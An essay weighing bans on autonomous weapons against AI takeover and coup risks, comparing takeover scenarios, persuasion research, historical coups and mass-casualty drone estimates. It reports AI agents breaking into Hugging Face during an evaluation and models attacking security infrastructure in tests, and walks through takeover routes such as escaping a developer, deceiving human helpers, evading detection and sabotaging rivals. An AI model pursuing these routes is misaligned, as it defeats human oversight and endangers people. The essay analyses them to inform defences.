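In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That year, people also used AI to help carry out cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. None of these cases is publicly known to have involved a weapon system.

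The hacking premise is therefore much more plausible than it was when *If you are worried about dangerous AI* treated highly capable hacking as a possibility for the next decade. But no one has publicly tested whether an AI that can break into a company's network could also take over an armed drone.

### Could an operator tell that something was wrong?

Even if an AI can get into military computers, a human operator may still be able to stop an attack. The pilot in the essay knows what the target is, but an AI that plans well would try to hide the target's identity. It could describe a government building as an enemy headquarters in another city, or change the coordinates after the crew had checked them.

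Artillery crews depend on other people to check the target, as Bogosian described from his own service. An officer or observer in the field requests fire on a set of coordinates, and a fire direction centre checks that the shells will not hit friendly troops or cause excessive damage to civilians. If the centre approves, it works out the firing angle and passes it to the gun crew. Nobody in the chain considers the whole decision. Bogosian's point was that human killing in war is already mechanical, but his account also shows that an intruder would have to deceive the staff of the fire direction centre. The check takes place there because the gun crew has only an angle, and the staff rely on maps and reports that may come from computers.

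A drone pilot gets more information than a gun crew, but nearly all of it arrives through the system that the intruder may control. In one of the tests behind GAO's 2018 report, the testers took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and manipulated the system. A pilot whose system has been taken over this way cannot rely on the video to check whether the order is false, and may have no way to notice that an AI controls the drone.

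A bomber's crew have a little more independence. They can recognise a city through the window, at least in daylight and clear weather, and they can turn back. This is the strongest reason to treat crewed and remote-controlled weapons differently. It applies less to a crew that launches a long-range missile at a target hundreds of kilometres away.

The best-known case of a person stopping an attack took place on a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how American warships dropped small depth charges near the submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The crew did not know whether war had begun. Launching the submarine's nuclear torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both gave it. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board,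 persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

Arkhipov's decision shows that a person at the scene can prevent a catastrophe without knowing the facts. But two other officers there had already agreed to launch because of a mistaken impression. Hendrycks and colleagues think any other submarine in Cuban waters that day would have launched its torpedo. And nobody was trying to deceive the crew, as a hostile AI would.

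Armies can make deception harder by requiring staff to confirm unusual orders through a separate channel, such as a call to a superior whose voice and code they know. Because AI can imitate voices, the code matters more, and it must be stored somewhere the intruder has not reached. Two-person rules also help, but only if the two people have different sources of information, because a second person looking at the same false map adds very little protection.

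Even if an AI could easily fool a human operator once, human operators may still be a useful safeguard against an attack that requires fooling people many times. To use 500 crewed aircraft, for example, an AI would need to keep hundreds of crews deceived at the same time, and one suspicious pilot could expose the operation with a phone call.

### Could the weapon itself refuse?

Bogosian's third reply was that a sufficiently capable autonomous weapon would be suspicious too. He thought it foolish to assume that a simple hack would work on a machine able to reason as well as the soldiers it replaced. If the machine understood the rules of war and its own duties, it would probably resist "strange and apparently unlawful orders" much as people do.

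No such weapon exists yet. A current drone that matches camera images to a target profile does not understand what a parliament is, so it cannot object to bombing one. Bogosian was writing about the far future, and his reply does not apply to the drones armies are buying now.

There is some evidence that training can make a more general AI system respect limits. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when given very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI both trained the models and designed the tests. The tests also measured only whether a model would break rules on its own, not whether it would recognize a forged order from someone posing as its commander. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the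 model during a task, because it did not want to depend on training alone.

An intruder with access to a drone's software might not need to trick it with forged orders. If the drone's code makes it refuse unlawful orders, the intruder could replace that code with a version that obeys them, which nobody can do to a human pilot. Bogosian's reply therefore works against forged orders but not against a corrupted update, which is the danger that autonomy makes worse.

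A weapon that can judge its orders also creates a new problem for people who fear misaligned AI. If its own goals can lead it to refuse an unlawful order, they can also lead it to refuse a lawful one, including an order to stop. Such a weapon could turn against its owners without being hacked.

Copies of the same system would also tend to make the same mistakes. If one drone accepted a false order, every other drone with the same software probably would too, whereas human crews differ in experience and temperament. Arkhipov, for example, disagreed with two officers who were in the same situation on the same submarine.

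## Would a hostile AI need weapons that armies have already built?

Taking weapons out of a hostile AI's reach would not help much if the AI could win without them. Several readers of Pfeifer's proposal to limit intelligent weapons made this objection. A LessWrong moderator thought a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons was reasonable, but rejected the claim that it was the first step towards alignment. The moderator wrote that killer robots "help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI takeover", because an AI without them could hire mercenaries.

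The moderator added that a ban would only reduce the harm from one kind of misaligned AI, without making any AI system's goals safer. Other ways to restrain such an AI include much better computer security and tighter control of the biology laboratories it might hire.

Another commenter in the discussion went further, arguing that access to weapons can never decide whether humanity survives. Suppose an AI uses weapons against its operators' wishes and they try to stop it. If they eventually succeed, the AI has caused a disaster, perhaps a terrible one, but people are still in charge. If they can never stop it, the AI was capable of acquiring weapons by itself.

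This argument assumes that access to weapons makes no difference to whether people could stop an AI. But people might be able to stop an AI that has only servers, and be unable to stop it once it has an army's drones to guard them. A weapons ban could prevent a takeover by such an AI, so the value of a ban depends largely on whether such AIs are likely and how long they would need weapons that armies have already built.

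Bogosian thought weapons would hardly matter to a very advanced AI, because it could also use social manipulation, hacking, biotechnology, nanotechnology or robots that it built itself. He doubted human precautions would limit a superintelligence at all. If he is right, his argument counts against better laboratory controls as much as against a weapons ban. Pfeifer accepted that if AI becomes that powerful that quickly, the only solution is a general ban on AI research. But Pfeifer expected far more people to support a halt to intelligent weapons, and hoped a general ban could follow.

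### Weapons in three takeover scenarios

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could win through sheer numbers. It takes far more computing power to train a large AI model than to run it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations per second:

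10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The inputs to this estimate are very uncertain, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the copies would outnumber US forces by more than ten to one.

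Because people could still unplug the servers, Karnofsky expected the AIs to look for a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and the allies could rent the property in their own names. If AIs already operated many military drones, he thought they might defend the headquarters quite easily. But he did not think they would strictly need those drones, because they could also make money, develop their own weapons or disable other people's equipment.

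Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods, tell a more detailed story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it. It then spends months earning money, befriending isolated people and supplying tools to criminals. It gets a human intermediary to put advanced robots in a remote barn. Later it causes a pandemic, and factories start to produce humanoid robots to replace the workers who have died. It becomes a superintelligence about three years after its creation. The guide's detailed plot summary does not mention Sable seizing an army's weapons.

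Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the story's ending and present the steps leading to it as illustrations. They give Sable some abilities that current models lack. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, removed several of these abilities and thought that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. It lists the changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

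AI 2027 (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives weapons more attention. The American president wonders whether it is safe to connect AI systems to military command networks. But in the darker of the two endings, the AI wins mainly because people trust it. It captures political institutions and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones only against the few survivors.

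These scenarios were written to show how a takeover could happen, so they are not evidence that one is likely. But they do show what people who fear a takeover think an AI would be short of at first: somewhere safe to run, people or robots to do physical work, and time. A hijacked arsenal could help with some of these, but none of the three scenarios depends on one.

### Human helpers and the risk of discovery

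The AI in each scenario also relies for a long time on people, most of whom do not know what they are helping with. Pfeifer answers the objection by arguing that this dependence makes the other routes riskier for the AI. Pfeifer thinks the chance of discovering a covert operation grows in proportion to its size and duration. An AI that cannot seize machines has to recruit people instead, and any of them might report it.

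Suppose that each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the operation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n helpers exposes it is then:

1 − 0.99^n

If each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing an AI's operation, the chance that it is exposed is about 10% with 10 helpers and 63% with 100. If each helper's chance is only 0.1%, the figure for 100 helpers falls to about 10%. The risk to the AI therefore depends on how suspicious the work looks as well as on how many people do it.

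Much of the work would not look suspicious. Someone who rents out server space or repairs a cooling system has no particular reason to call the police. One commenter told Pfeifer that an AI might not need to hide, because NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, already had a chatbot as its chief executive, and the chatbot could order employees to transfer money.

Pfeifer's answer is more convincing about soldiers than about technicians. Pfeifer considered an army of mercenaries very unlikely because so many people would have to take orders from a machine to harm their own communities. An AI could avoid part of this problem by posing as a human employer. But a force of 10,000 fighters would also need bases and supplies, which are hard to hide, and the fighters would know they were being asked to kill. Human helpers could therefore replace robots fairly well in an office or laboratory,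 but they would be a poor substitute for a fleet of armed drones. A weapons ban would make it much harder for an AI to use force openly, though it would not affect less visible methods.

However, a patient AI might not want to use open force early on. One commenter argued that even firing every nuclear weapon would not wipe out humanity, and that launching a few would probably harm the AI's own cause, because people would see the danger, unite, halt AI research and unplug the computers. Bombing a parliament with hijacked drones would give people the same warning. A weapons ban therefore mostly blocks an attack that a careful AI would avoid until it was confident of winning, though a confused or hurried AI might attack anyway.

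### Can AI persuade people to help it?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can persuade people to act. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. As a baseline, some participants instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

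The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with the baseline, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI systems also beat 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

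The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the baseline, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

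Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and the AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Persuading someone to give away a pound they have just received is very different from recruiting a fighter. The donation is legal, cheap, admirable and quick, whereas a fighter risks prison or death, may have to deceive friends and family, and has to stay committed for months. The participants had also signed up for paid conversations, while most people would ignore a stranger who messaged them about joining an armed group.

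The average effect may be the wrong measure, though, because an AI would not have to persuade the average person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it approached 10 million people and one in 100,000 agreed to do something dangerous. It would have 100 recruits, but if one in 10,000 of the people it approached told the police, there would also be 1,000 reports. The AI could reduce the number of reports by starting with small, innocent requests or by picking out likely recruits in advance.

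In the same study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. These claims were about public policy, and people may be more suspicious of a stranger who asks them for a favour. But the result gives little support to the idea that a helper would see through a good cover story.

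Repeated contact might also produce more lasting loyalty than a single chat, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Yudkowsky and Soares give a suggestive example in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on their book's website. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT, large numbers of users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to build a following. They also mention that an AI system led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Both cases show that AI can unintentionally prompt many people to act, but neither complaining to a company nor attending a parade requires much sacrifice.

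### Three levels of AI

How useful seizable weapons are to a hostile AI depends heavily on its abilities. One kind of agent hacks well but makes mistakes in long plans and cannot stay hidden for long. Pfeifer's chatbot that falls into a bad loop would be an example. Such an agent has almost no chance of gaining lasting control over people, with or without weapons. If it hijacked a thousand armed drones, it could kill thousands of people in an afternoon, but it would soon run out of drones it could use. Small explosive drones work only once, larger ones need fuel, ammunition and ground crews, and nobody would willingly arm more for it.

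A ban would therefore save people from an error-prone agent but do little to prevent a takeover. The parity claim is also weaker for this agent, because flying many remote-controlled drones at once without making mistakes would be harder for it than changing one target profile before a fleet of autonomous drones took off.

Weapons would probably matter most to AIs about as capable as human experts. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs are vulnerable early on, when people can still find their servers and attack them or cut the power. A drone fleet guarding their headquarters could make a government hesitate while the AIs built something stronger. Armed drones could also force technicians to keep working. The AIs would need those technicians because few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers, according to a passage that a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI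 quoted in a comment. The reader expected this to change soon. Until it does, an AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity supply.

Hostile AIs with millions of copies could assign one to every remote-controlled drone, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would do little to stop them. If both kinds were banned, the AIs would still have another way to get protection. Karnofsky suggested that they might make a deal with a government, which could defend them with ordinary soldiers. In AI 2027, intelligence agencies similarly fear that an escaped AI would ally itself with a foreign adversary.

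A superintelligence might have little use for existing weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one would need no robots, only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Suppose that seizing drones would raise an expert-level AI's chance of success from 20% to 30%. If a superintelligence already had a 99% chance without them, drones could add at most 1 percentage point.

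That argument depends on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of equipment. If even a superintelligence would need many months to run experiments and build factories, it would probably be vulnerable at first too. Seized weapons could help it survive those months, much as they would help an expert-level AI.

The benefit of a ban also depends on how long AI stays at the middle level. AI 2027 forecasts nine months between an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and a superintelligence, while Sable takes about three years. An expert-level AI that expected to become much stronger would have good reason to wait quietly. But it might act sooner if its developers were about to replace it or a rival AI was catching up. Within months of its release, Sable worries most about competing AI projects and sabotages the companies behind them.

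### A weapons ban and other precautions

Since a hostile AI could take several routes, the most useful precautions are those that block the likeliest ones or several at once.

| Precaution | What it would block | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Hijacking machines that choose their own targets | Remote-controlled and crewed weapons; every route without weapons |
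| Ban on remote-controlled weapons as well | Most direct use of existing armed machines | Crewed weapons with corrupted software; weapons the AI builds; every route without weapons |
| Better computer security | Theft of weapons, money, computing power and copies of the AI | Help from people, willing or deceived |
| Laboratory controls | Engineered disease | Routes that need no biology; laboratories in countries without controls |
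| In-person checks on bank accounts | Accounts that an AI opens by itself | Accounts that human allies open for it |
| Inspection of weapons makers | Secret production of new weapons | Weapons that armies already own |
| Limits on general-purpose robots | Replacement of the workers an AI depends on | Paying or threatening those workers |
| Emergency shutdown of data centres | An AI that people have noticed and located | Copies running elsewhere |

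Computer security protects against the widest range of threats. It would make weapons harder to hijack and make it harder for an AI to escape from its developer or steal money. Even Sable, an AI invented to show that humanity would lose, cannot get into some military AI laboratories because their networks have no outside connection.

Pfeifer suggested in-person checks on bank accounts as a defence against an AI that grows rich and hires people. These checks would stop an AI from opening an account under a false name, but they wouldn't stop a human ally from opening one under a real name. This weakness is serious because Karnofsky expected humans to officially own an AI's headquarters. Pfeifer also wanted closer scrutiny of weapons makers, arguing that an AI building weapons in secret would need either a hidden factory or a shell company.

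Limits on robots would preserve a different weakness, an AI's dependence on human workers. The reader of Understanding AI wanted politicians to consider banning robots that can do physical jobs that only people can do now, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, a personal essay prompted by AI 2027, proposes a similar limit because the scenario's outcome depends on robots. Such a limit could hinder a hostile AI more than a weapons ban would, since seized weapons cannot keep a power station running. But it would cost the economy far more, because it would rule out useful robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes.

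A data-centre shutdown acts on the AI itself. In AI 2027, officials agree to prepare a shutdown of any site where somebody detects suspicious behaviour. This would work best against an error-prone agent that people notice early, and worst against an AI that has already copied itself to unknown servers.

A weapons ban does have one advantage over better security, because an AI can't hack a drone that nobody has built. If armies rely on security instead, defenders have to keep finding and fixing flaws before the AI can exploit them, which becomes harder as AI improves. Armies could keep their drones and still get some of the same protection by arming them by hand.

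People who worry about AI may also have to choose what to campaign for. When Pfeifer urged them to focus on weapons before "more abstract theories of alignment", a commenter objected that this would take effort away from preventing human extinction. Governments face less of a conflict because the diplomats who negotiate weapons treaties don't also inspect laboratories or secure networks. But a small campaign group that finds the pandemic in the Sable story or AI 2027 more plausible than a drone attack would do better to campaign for laboratory controls than for a weapons ban.

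## Do unmanned forces make it easier for a few people to seize power?

A hostile AI might be able to win without an army's weapons, but a president who wants to stay in office illegally, or a general who wants to replace the president, usually needs the army. Thousands of people have to guard ministries, block roads, arrest opponents and perhaps shoot at crowds, and any of them can refuse. If machines do the same work for whoever holds the command codes, a plotter needs far fewer willing helpers. This could happen with machines that work as designed, without any hacking or misalignment.

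A commenter on Bogosian's 2017 defence of AI weapons described a president who loses an election but keeps the codes to an "invincible robot army". The commenter argued that human soldiers and Secret Service agents would escort the loser out of the White House because they have learned to respect elections, but that the agents would have to leave instead if they faced a robot army. Another commenter worried that with such weapons a regime would no longer have to offer its people anything in return for their obedience.

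### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken charge of the country. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded almost everyone in the country who carried a gun. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and sent several thousand soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

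Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, known as the White House. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect it. Some climbed onto the tanks and talked to the crews, and part of one tank battalion went over to Yeltsin's side. The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night and gave a leading role to Alpha, a KGB special forces unit. Alpha's officers looked over the site, concluded that an assault would end in a bloodbath, and did not carry it out. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

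The plotters made other mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin at the start, and some of them seem to have lost their nerve. But at the decisive moment they had no unit willing to attack. If they had controlled a fleet of drones that accepted the defence minister's codes, only a handful of men at the top could have stopped the assault.

Refusal does not always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal also does not always protect the side that deserves it, since soldiers decide for themselves whom to obey. In October 1993 Yeltsin was in conflict with the Russian parliament and ordered tanks to fire on the same White House. The generals hesitated and then obeyed.

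Still, defections by soldiers or police helped to bring down leaders in Armenia in 2018 and in Sudan and Bolivia in 2019, although people dispute whether the Bolivian case was itself a coup. Bogosian argued in 2017 that peaceful resistance works better than violence, so citizens lose little if they can no longer outfight the state. A commenter replied by citing the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful movements often succeed by persuading members of the regime to defect. That is much harder if the essential members are robots.

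### How many people have to agree?

Remote-controlled weapons still need people, sometimes many. The US Air Force estimated around 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took roughly 170 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts. A small explosive quadcopter needs only a pilot and someone to prepare it.

Unmanned forces need fewer people, and those people are also easier to replace if they refuse an order. A tank crew that refuses still has the tank, as the plotters in Moscow discovered, but an officer can hand a drone pilot's controls to somebody else.

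Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president wants to attack protesters and that one officer in ten would go along with it. If the president has 1,000 tanks, each under an officer who decides for its crew, about 100 will attack, and some of the other 900 may defend the protesters. If the president instead has 1,000 small remote-controlled drones and 1,000 pilots, about 100 pilots will fly. But each can fly ten drones in turn, so at half an hour per flight, they could use all 1,000 drones in five hours. With 1,000 autonomous drones that need a single launch order, the president needs only one willing officer and can choose that person months in advance.

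| Force | Who must cooperate | What happens if someone refuses | How a leader could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | Crews, their officers and the people who supply them | The leader loses the weapon and may face it | Replace the officers or bring in troops from another region |
| Remote-controlled | Pilots and ground crews | The drone waits until somebody else flies it | Gather the willing pilots in one place or hire foreigners |
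| Autonomous | Whoever can authorise a launch, and ground crews | The fleet stays on the ground only if nobody else can authorise it | Put a few loyal people in the key posts |

So remote control weakens the check, and autonomy removes most of it. Distance also weakens it, because a pilot at a distant base cannot talk to the people they might have to shoot, the way the crews in Moscow could.

Ground crews are the main human check on an autonomous fleet, since somebody has to charge, load and move the drones. The AI Horizon essay suggested arming weapons by hand as a defence against hackers, and this would therefore also help against a coup. But one technician can prepare many small drones without knowing what they are for. A commenter on Bogosian's post expected that some future weapons might maintain and repair themselves, so that they could serve "fewer people's interests" than a fighter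 jet does.

Bogosian did not find this very alarming at the time. He replied that governments already have fighter jets and armoured vehicles that no private citizen can match, and that revolutions have never been contests of firepower. Killing is a small part of how a state suppresses dissent, he argued, because the state also needs information and cooperation from the population. He thought armed robots were terrible at getting either. This is a good answer to the fear that drones will defeat armed rebels, since rebels usually lose a straightforward battle anyway. It is less convincing in the case of the defeated president, who can ignore the countryside and needs to hold only a few buildings in the capital until his opponents give up.

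### Who has studied the danger, and do they want a ban?

The most detailed study of such plots is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. In the most obvious route it describes, a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that one person. In a less visible route, the leader of an AI company secretly trains the company's systems to be loyal to the leader. Military robots built on those systems could pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could oppose the group.

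Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards that do not depend on banning autonomous weapons. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, search their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems with several other parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's drones turned out to serve someone else, the army could use other suppliers' drones against them.

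In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which nobody has to plan a coup. They argue that states treat their citizens tolerably well partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government cannot badly mistreat its security forces, or the people it recruits them from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI could weaken both restraints and give the government enough surveillance to break up protests before they grow.

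Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Elections might continue in a country run largely by AI, but the government would lose little by ignoring the voters.

A weapons ban would address only part of this problem, since it would leave tax revenue, surveillance and the courts unchanged. In their summary of what is needed, Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and for governance that protects human influence across society, but do not mention a weapons ban. They concede that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

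*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls before machines can do most of the work of clerks and police officers, the state will still need people. This objection applies less to a coup, because a plotter does not have to replace a whole society and could manage with enough drones to control one city for a week.

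Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument to a much larger audience with his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, which caused a great deal of discussion online (Fortune, 2026). Amodei imagines "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", with one powerful AI coordinating them across the world (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder, he lists such swarms among four technologies that autocracies could use against their own citizens, along with mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy.

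Amodei does not ask for a ban either. He thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies, and his main worry is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". He recommends great caution in developing these weapons, and SiliconANGLE reports that he also wants new laws to protect civil liberties. In March 2026, during his company's dispute with the Pentagon, he said that soldiers can question an unlawful order, but that a single leader could command ten million autonomous drones if governments handle the technology badly (Business Today, 2026).

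So the people who have analysed this danger in most detail mostly want to control who can command the machines, partly because they also fear foreign autocracies. A democracy that gives up autonomous weapons is safer from its own president but may be more vulnerable to a neighbour that keeps them.

### A defender of the weapons changes his emphasis

In 2017 Bogosian admitted that an army of robots as intelligent as people would let leaders crush a rebellion without worrying about their troops' loyalty, but he thought this too speculative to plan for. In later writing he took it much more seriously. He still thought autonomous weapons were more likely to do good than harm, and that campaigning against them was a waste of effort. But he wanted the debate to shift from accidents and moral dilemmas to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, which he called a more important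 and more neglected question.

He was unsure which side the weapons would favor in such a struggle. Automation could weaken a ruler by shrinking the army. The crew of an ordinary anti-aircraft gun can leave it to guard the palace gates against demonstrators, but an automatic gun can only shoot at aircraft. Armed machines on the streets might also provoke more people to rebel. Still, he saw a small but serious chance of lasting autocracy, and judged the possible harm greater than the possible benefit.

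Unmanned forces would offer some protection against military coups. Many governments fall to their own armed forces, and machines that obey the lawful government would not join a rebellious general. They also would not loot, rape or take revenge. A fragile democracy whose army might rebel might be safer if that army were partly automated, provided that its elected leaders were not themselves the threat.

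But when a reader pressed Bogosian, he conceded that bad regimes would probably gain most of the extra stability, because liberal states would be less willing to police their own people with such weapons. I think this concession is more damaging than he acknowledged.

A dictator whose police might desert has a strong reason to buy unmanned weapons, because machines can't desert. A stable democracy has less reason to, since it needs little protection from rebels.

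### Safeguards short of a ban

Designers could build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, and Bogosian expected machines with general intelligence to refuse them. A commenter pointed out that many machines, each built for a narrow task, could together replace human forces without general intelligence. Bogosian answered that such machines might be easier to give rules to.

He later supported a simple rule that autonomous weapons must never target the country's own people. A drone's camera cannot tell a citizen from a foreigner, so the rule might have to depend on location, with software that keeps the drone from arming inside the national borders. That would suit the United States better than Ukraine or Taiwan, which want drones mainly to fight an invader on their own territory. The rule also lasts only until someone changes the software, and a president who can order updates can order one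 that removes it.

Countries could therefore divide the authority to use or alter the weapons. The United States already puts code locks on nuclear weapons, but these mostly stop subordinates from firing without permission. To prevent a coup, a lock would have to restrain the person at the top. Amodei has suggested that oversight might involve branches of government other than the executive. For example, a legislature or court could hold some of the codes.

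Suppose drones will arm within their own country only if three of five officials enter their codes, and each official has a 20% chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the plotter has about a 6% chance of getting three codes, compared with 20% if one particular official's code is enough. If the president appoints all five, they will not decide independently, and requiring three codes adds much less protection. The requirement also slows a legitimate defence, and an enemy could disable the drones by killing three of the officials.

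The commenter who had imagined the robot army proposed the most democratic version. Every citizen would hold a cryptographic key, and the weapons would obey the result of a vote. Because a majority could vote to attack a minority, the commenter also proposed building constitutional rights into the weapons.

Legal limits on domestic use are a more familiar safeguard. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using federal troops to enforce the law, though other statutes allow exceptions. Such a law works partly because officers know it and may refuse to break it. It would constrain an autonomous drone only if the limit were programmed into the drone's software, so a country that automates its forces would have to write some of its statutes into code.

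### Would a treaty apply at home?

A treaty on warfare might not stop a government from using autonomous weapons on its own citizens. The CCW originally covered wars between states. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A new CCW protocol with the same scope could prohibit an army from using autonomous drones against enemy infantry but still let police use them against a crowd. Similarly, chemical weapons law forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it.

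A treaty that banned making and owning the weapons would do much more to prevent a seizure of power. A leader ready to overthrow the constitution would be unlikely to obey a treaty, but he could not seize a fleet that his country had never built. He would have to build one first, which would take time and give generals, legislators and journalists a chance to notice.

A ban's effect also depends on which weapons it covers. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, as in the ICRC's version of the two-tier approach, would cover the autonomous drones most useful against crowds. It would still allow autonomous drones that destroy vehicles, which a plotter could use against loyal troops in tanks. Remote-controlled drones would also remain legal, so a plotter could still try to find a hundred willing pilots.

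## Are autonomous weapons a catastrophic danger in themselves?

Killing a whole crowd with remote-controlled drones takes a lot of pilots. Autonomous drones remove that limit. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) gave this as one reason for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, to take the weapons seriously. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, also argued that autonomous weapons could start or worsen a war between nuclear powers. He thought a treaty would also be useful practice for governing AGI, but the first two arguments don't depend on that or on any AI turning hostile.

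### The $400 death

Aguirre counts something as a weapon of mass destruction if one person can use it to kill many people directly, with very little support. Rifles, tanks and bombers don't qualify, because an army using them needs roughly twice as many soldiers to kill twice as many people. Tiny drones that carry explosive charges and find people by themselves would qualify.

Aguirre assumed that mass production could bring the price of such a drone down to $100, that half of the drones would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost:

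$100 ÷ 0.5 × 2 = $400 per death

Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, or $400 per death. For comparison, he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb would kill about 200,000 people in downtown San Francisco. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and at $80 million the cost per death would be the same. But a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces its first warhead, and the drones would need no comparable upfront investment.

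Drones would also leave the city standing and let the attacker choose whom to kill. Aguirre thought this made them more likely to be used than nuclear weapons, since attackers could tell themselves they were killing only people who deserved it.

Of the objections Bogosian raised in the comments, the most damaging concerns range. He wrote that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that could fly one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. In a city with 25,000 residents per square kilometre, only about 800 people live within 100 metres of any given point, so a container full of $100 drones would hold far more drones than there are people within their range.

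Space would also be tight. Aguirre thought that enough drones to kill 100,000 people might fit into one 40-foot shipping container. At his success rate, that would take 200,000 drones. Each would have about a third of a litre of space, the volume of a drinks can, even if the container held no launching equipment.

Better drones could fly far enough, but the longer flights would give people more warning. Bogosian guessed that a swarm would fly at 20 kilometres per hour between buildings, so it would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. The first explosions would alert people nearby, who would warn others by phone. Most people are indoors or in vehicles, and drones that could break through walls would be larger and more expensive. A city that expected such attacks could put light roofs over its pavements and install defences that shoot drones down. Releasing the drones from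 many places would shorten the flights but make the attack harder to coordinate, especially if the drones' signals were jammed.

Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He objected that Bogosian assumed defences would improve while attackers did not, and that governments would pay to protect every soft target. He added that even if Bogosian was right, people would have to live with the expense and the fear. Bogosian answered that he didn't think the drones would be so destructive even against an unprepared city.

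Bogosian and Aguirre were closer on who might carry out such an attack. Bogosian thought no terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were the greater danger for attacks that kill a thousand or more people, but added that manufacturers export drones into conflict zones and that states lose weapons or pass them on.

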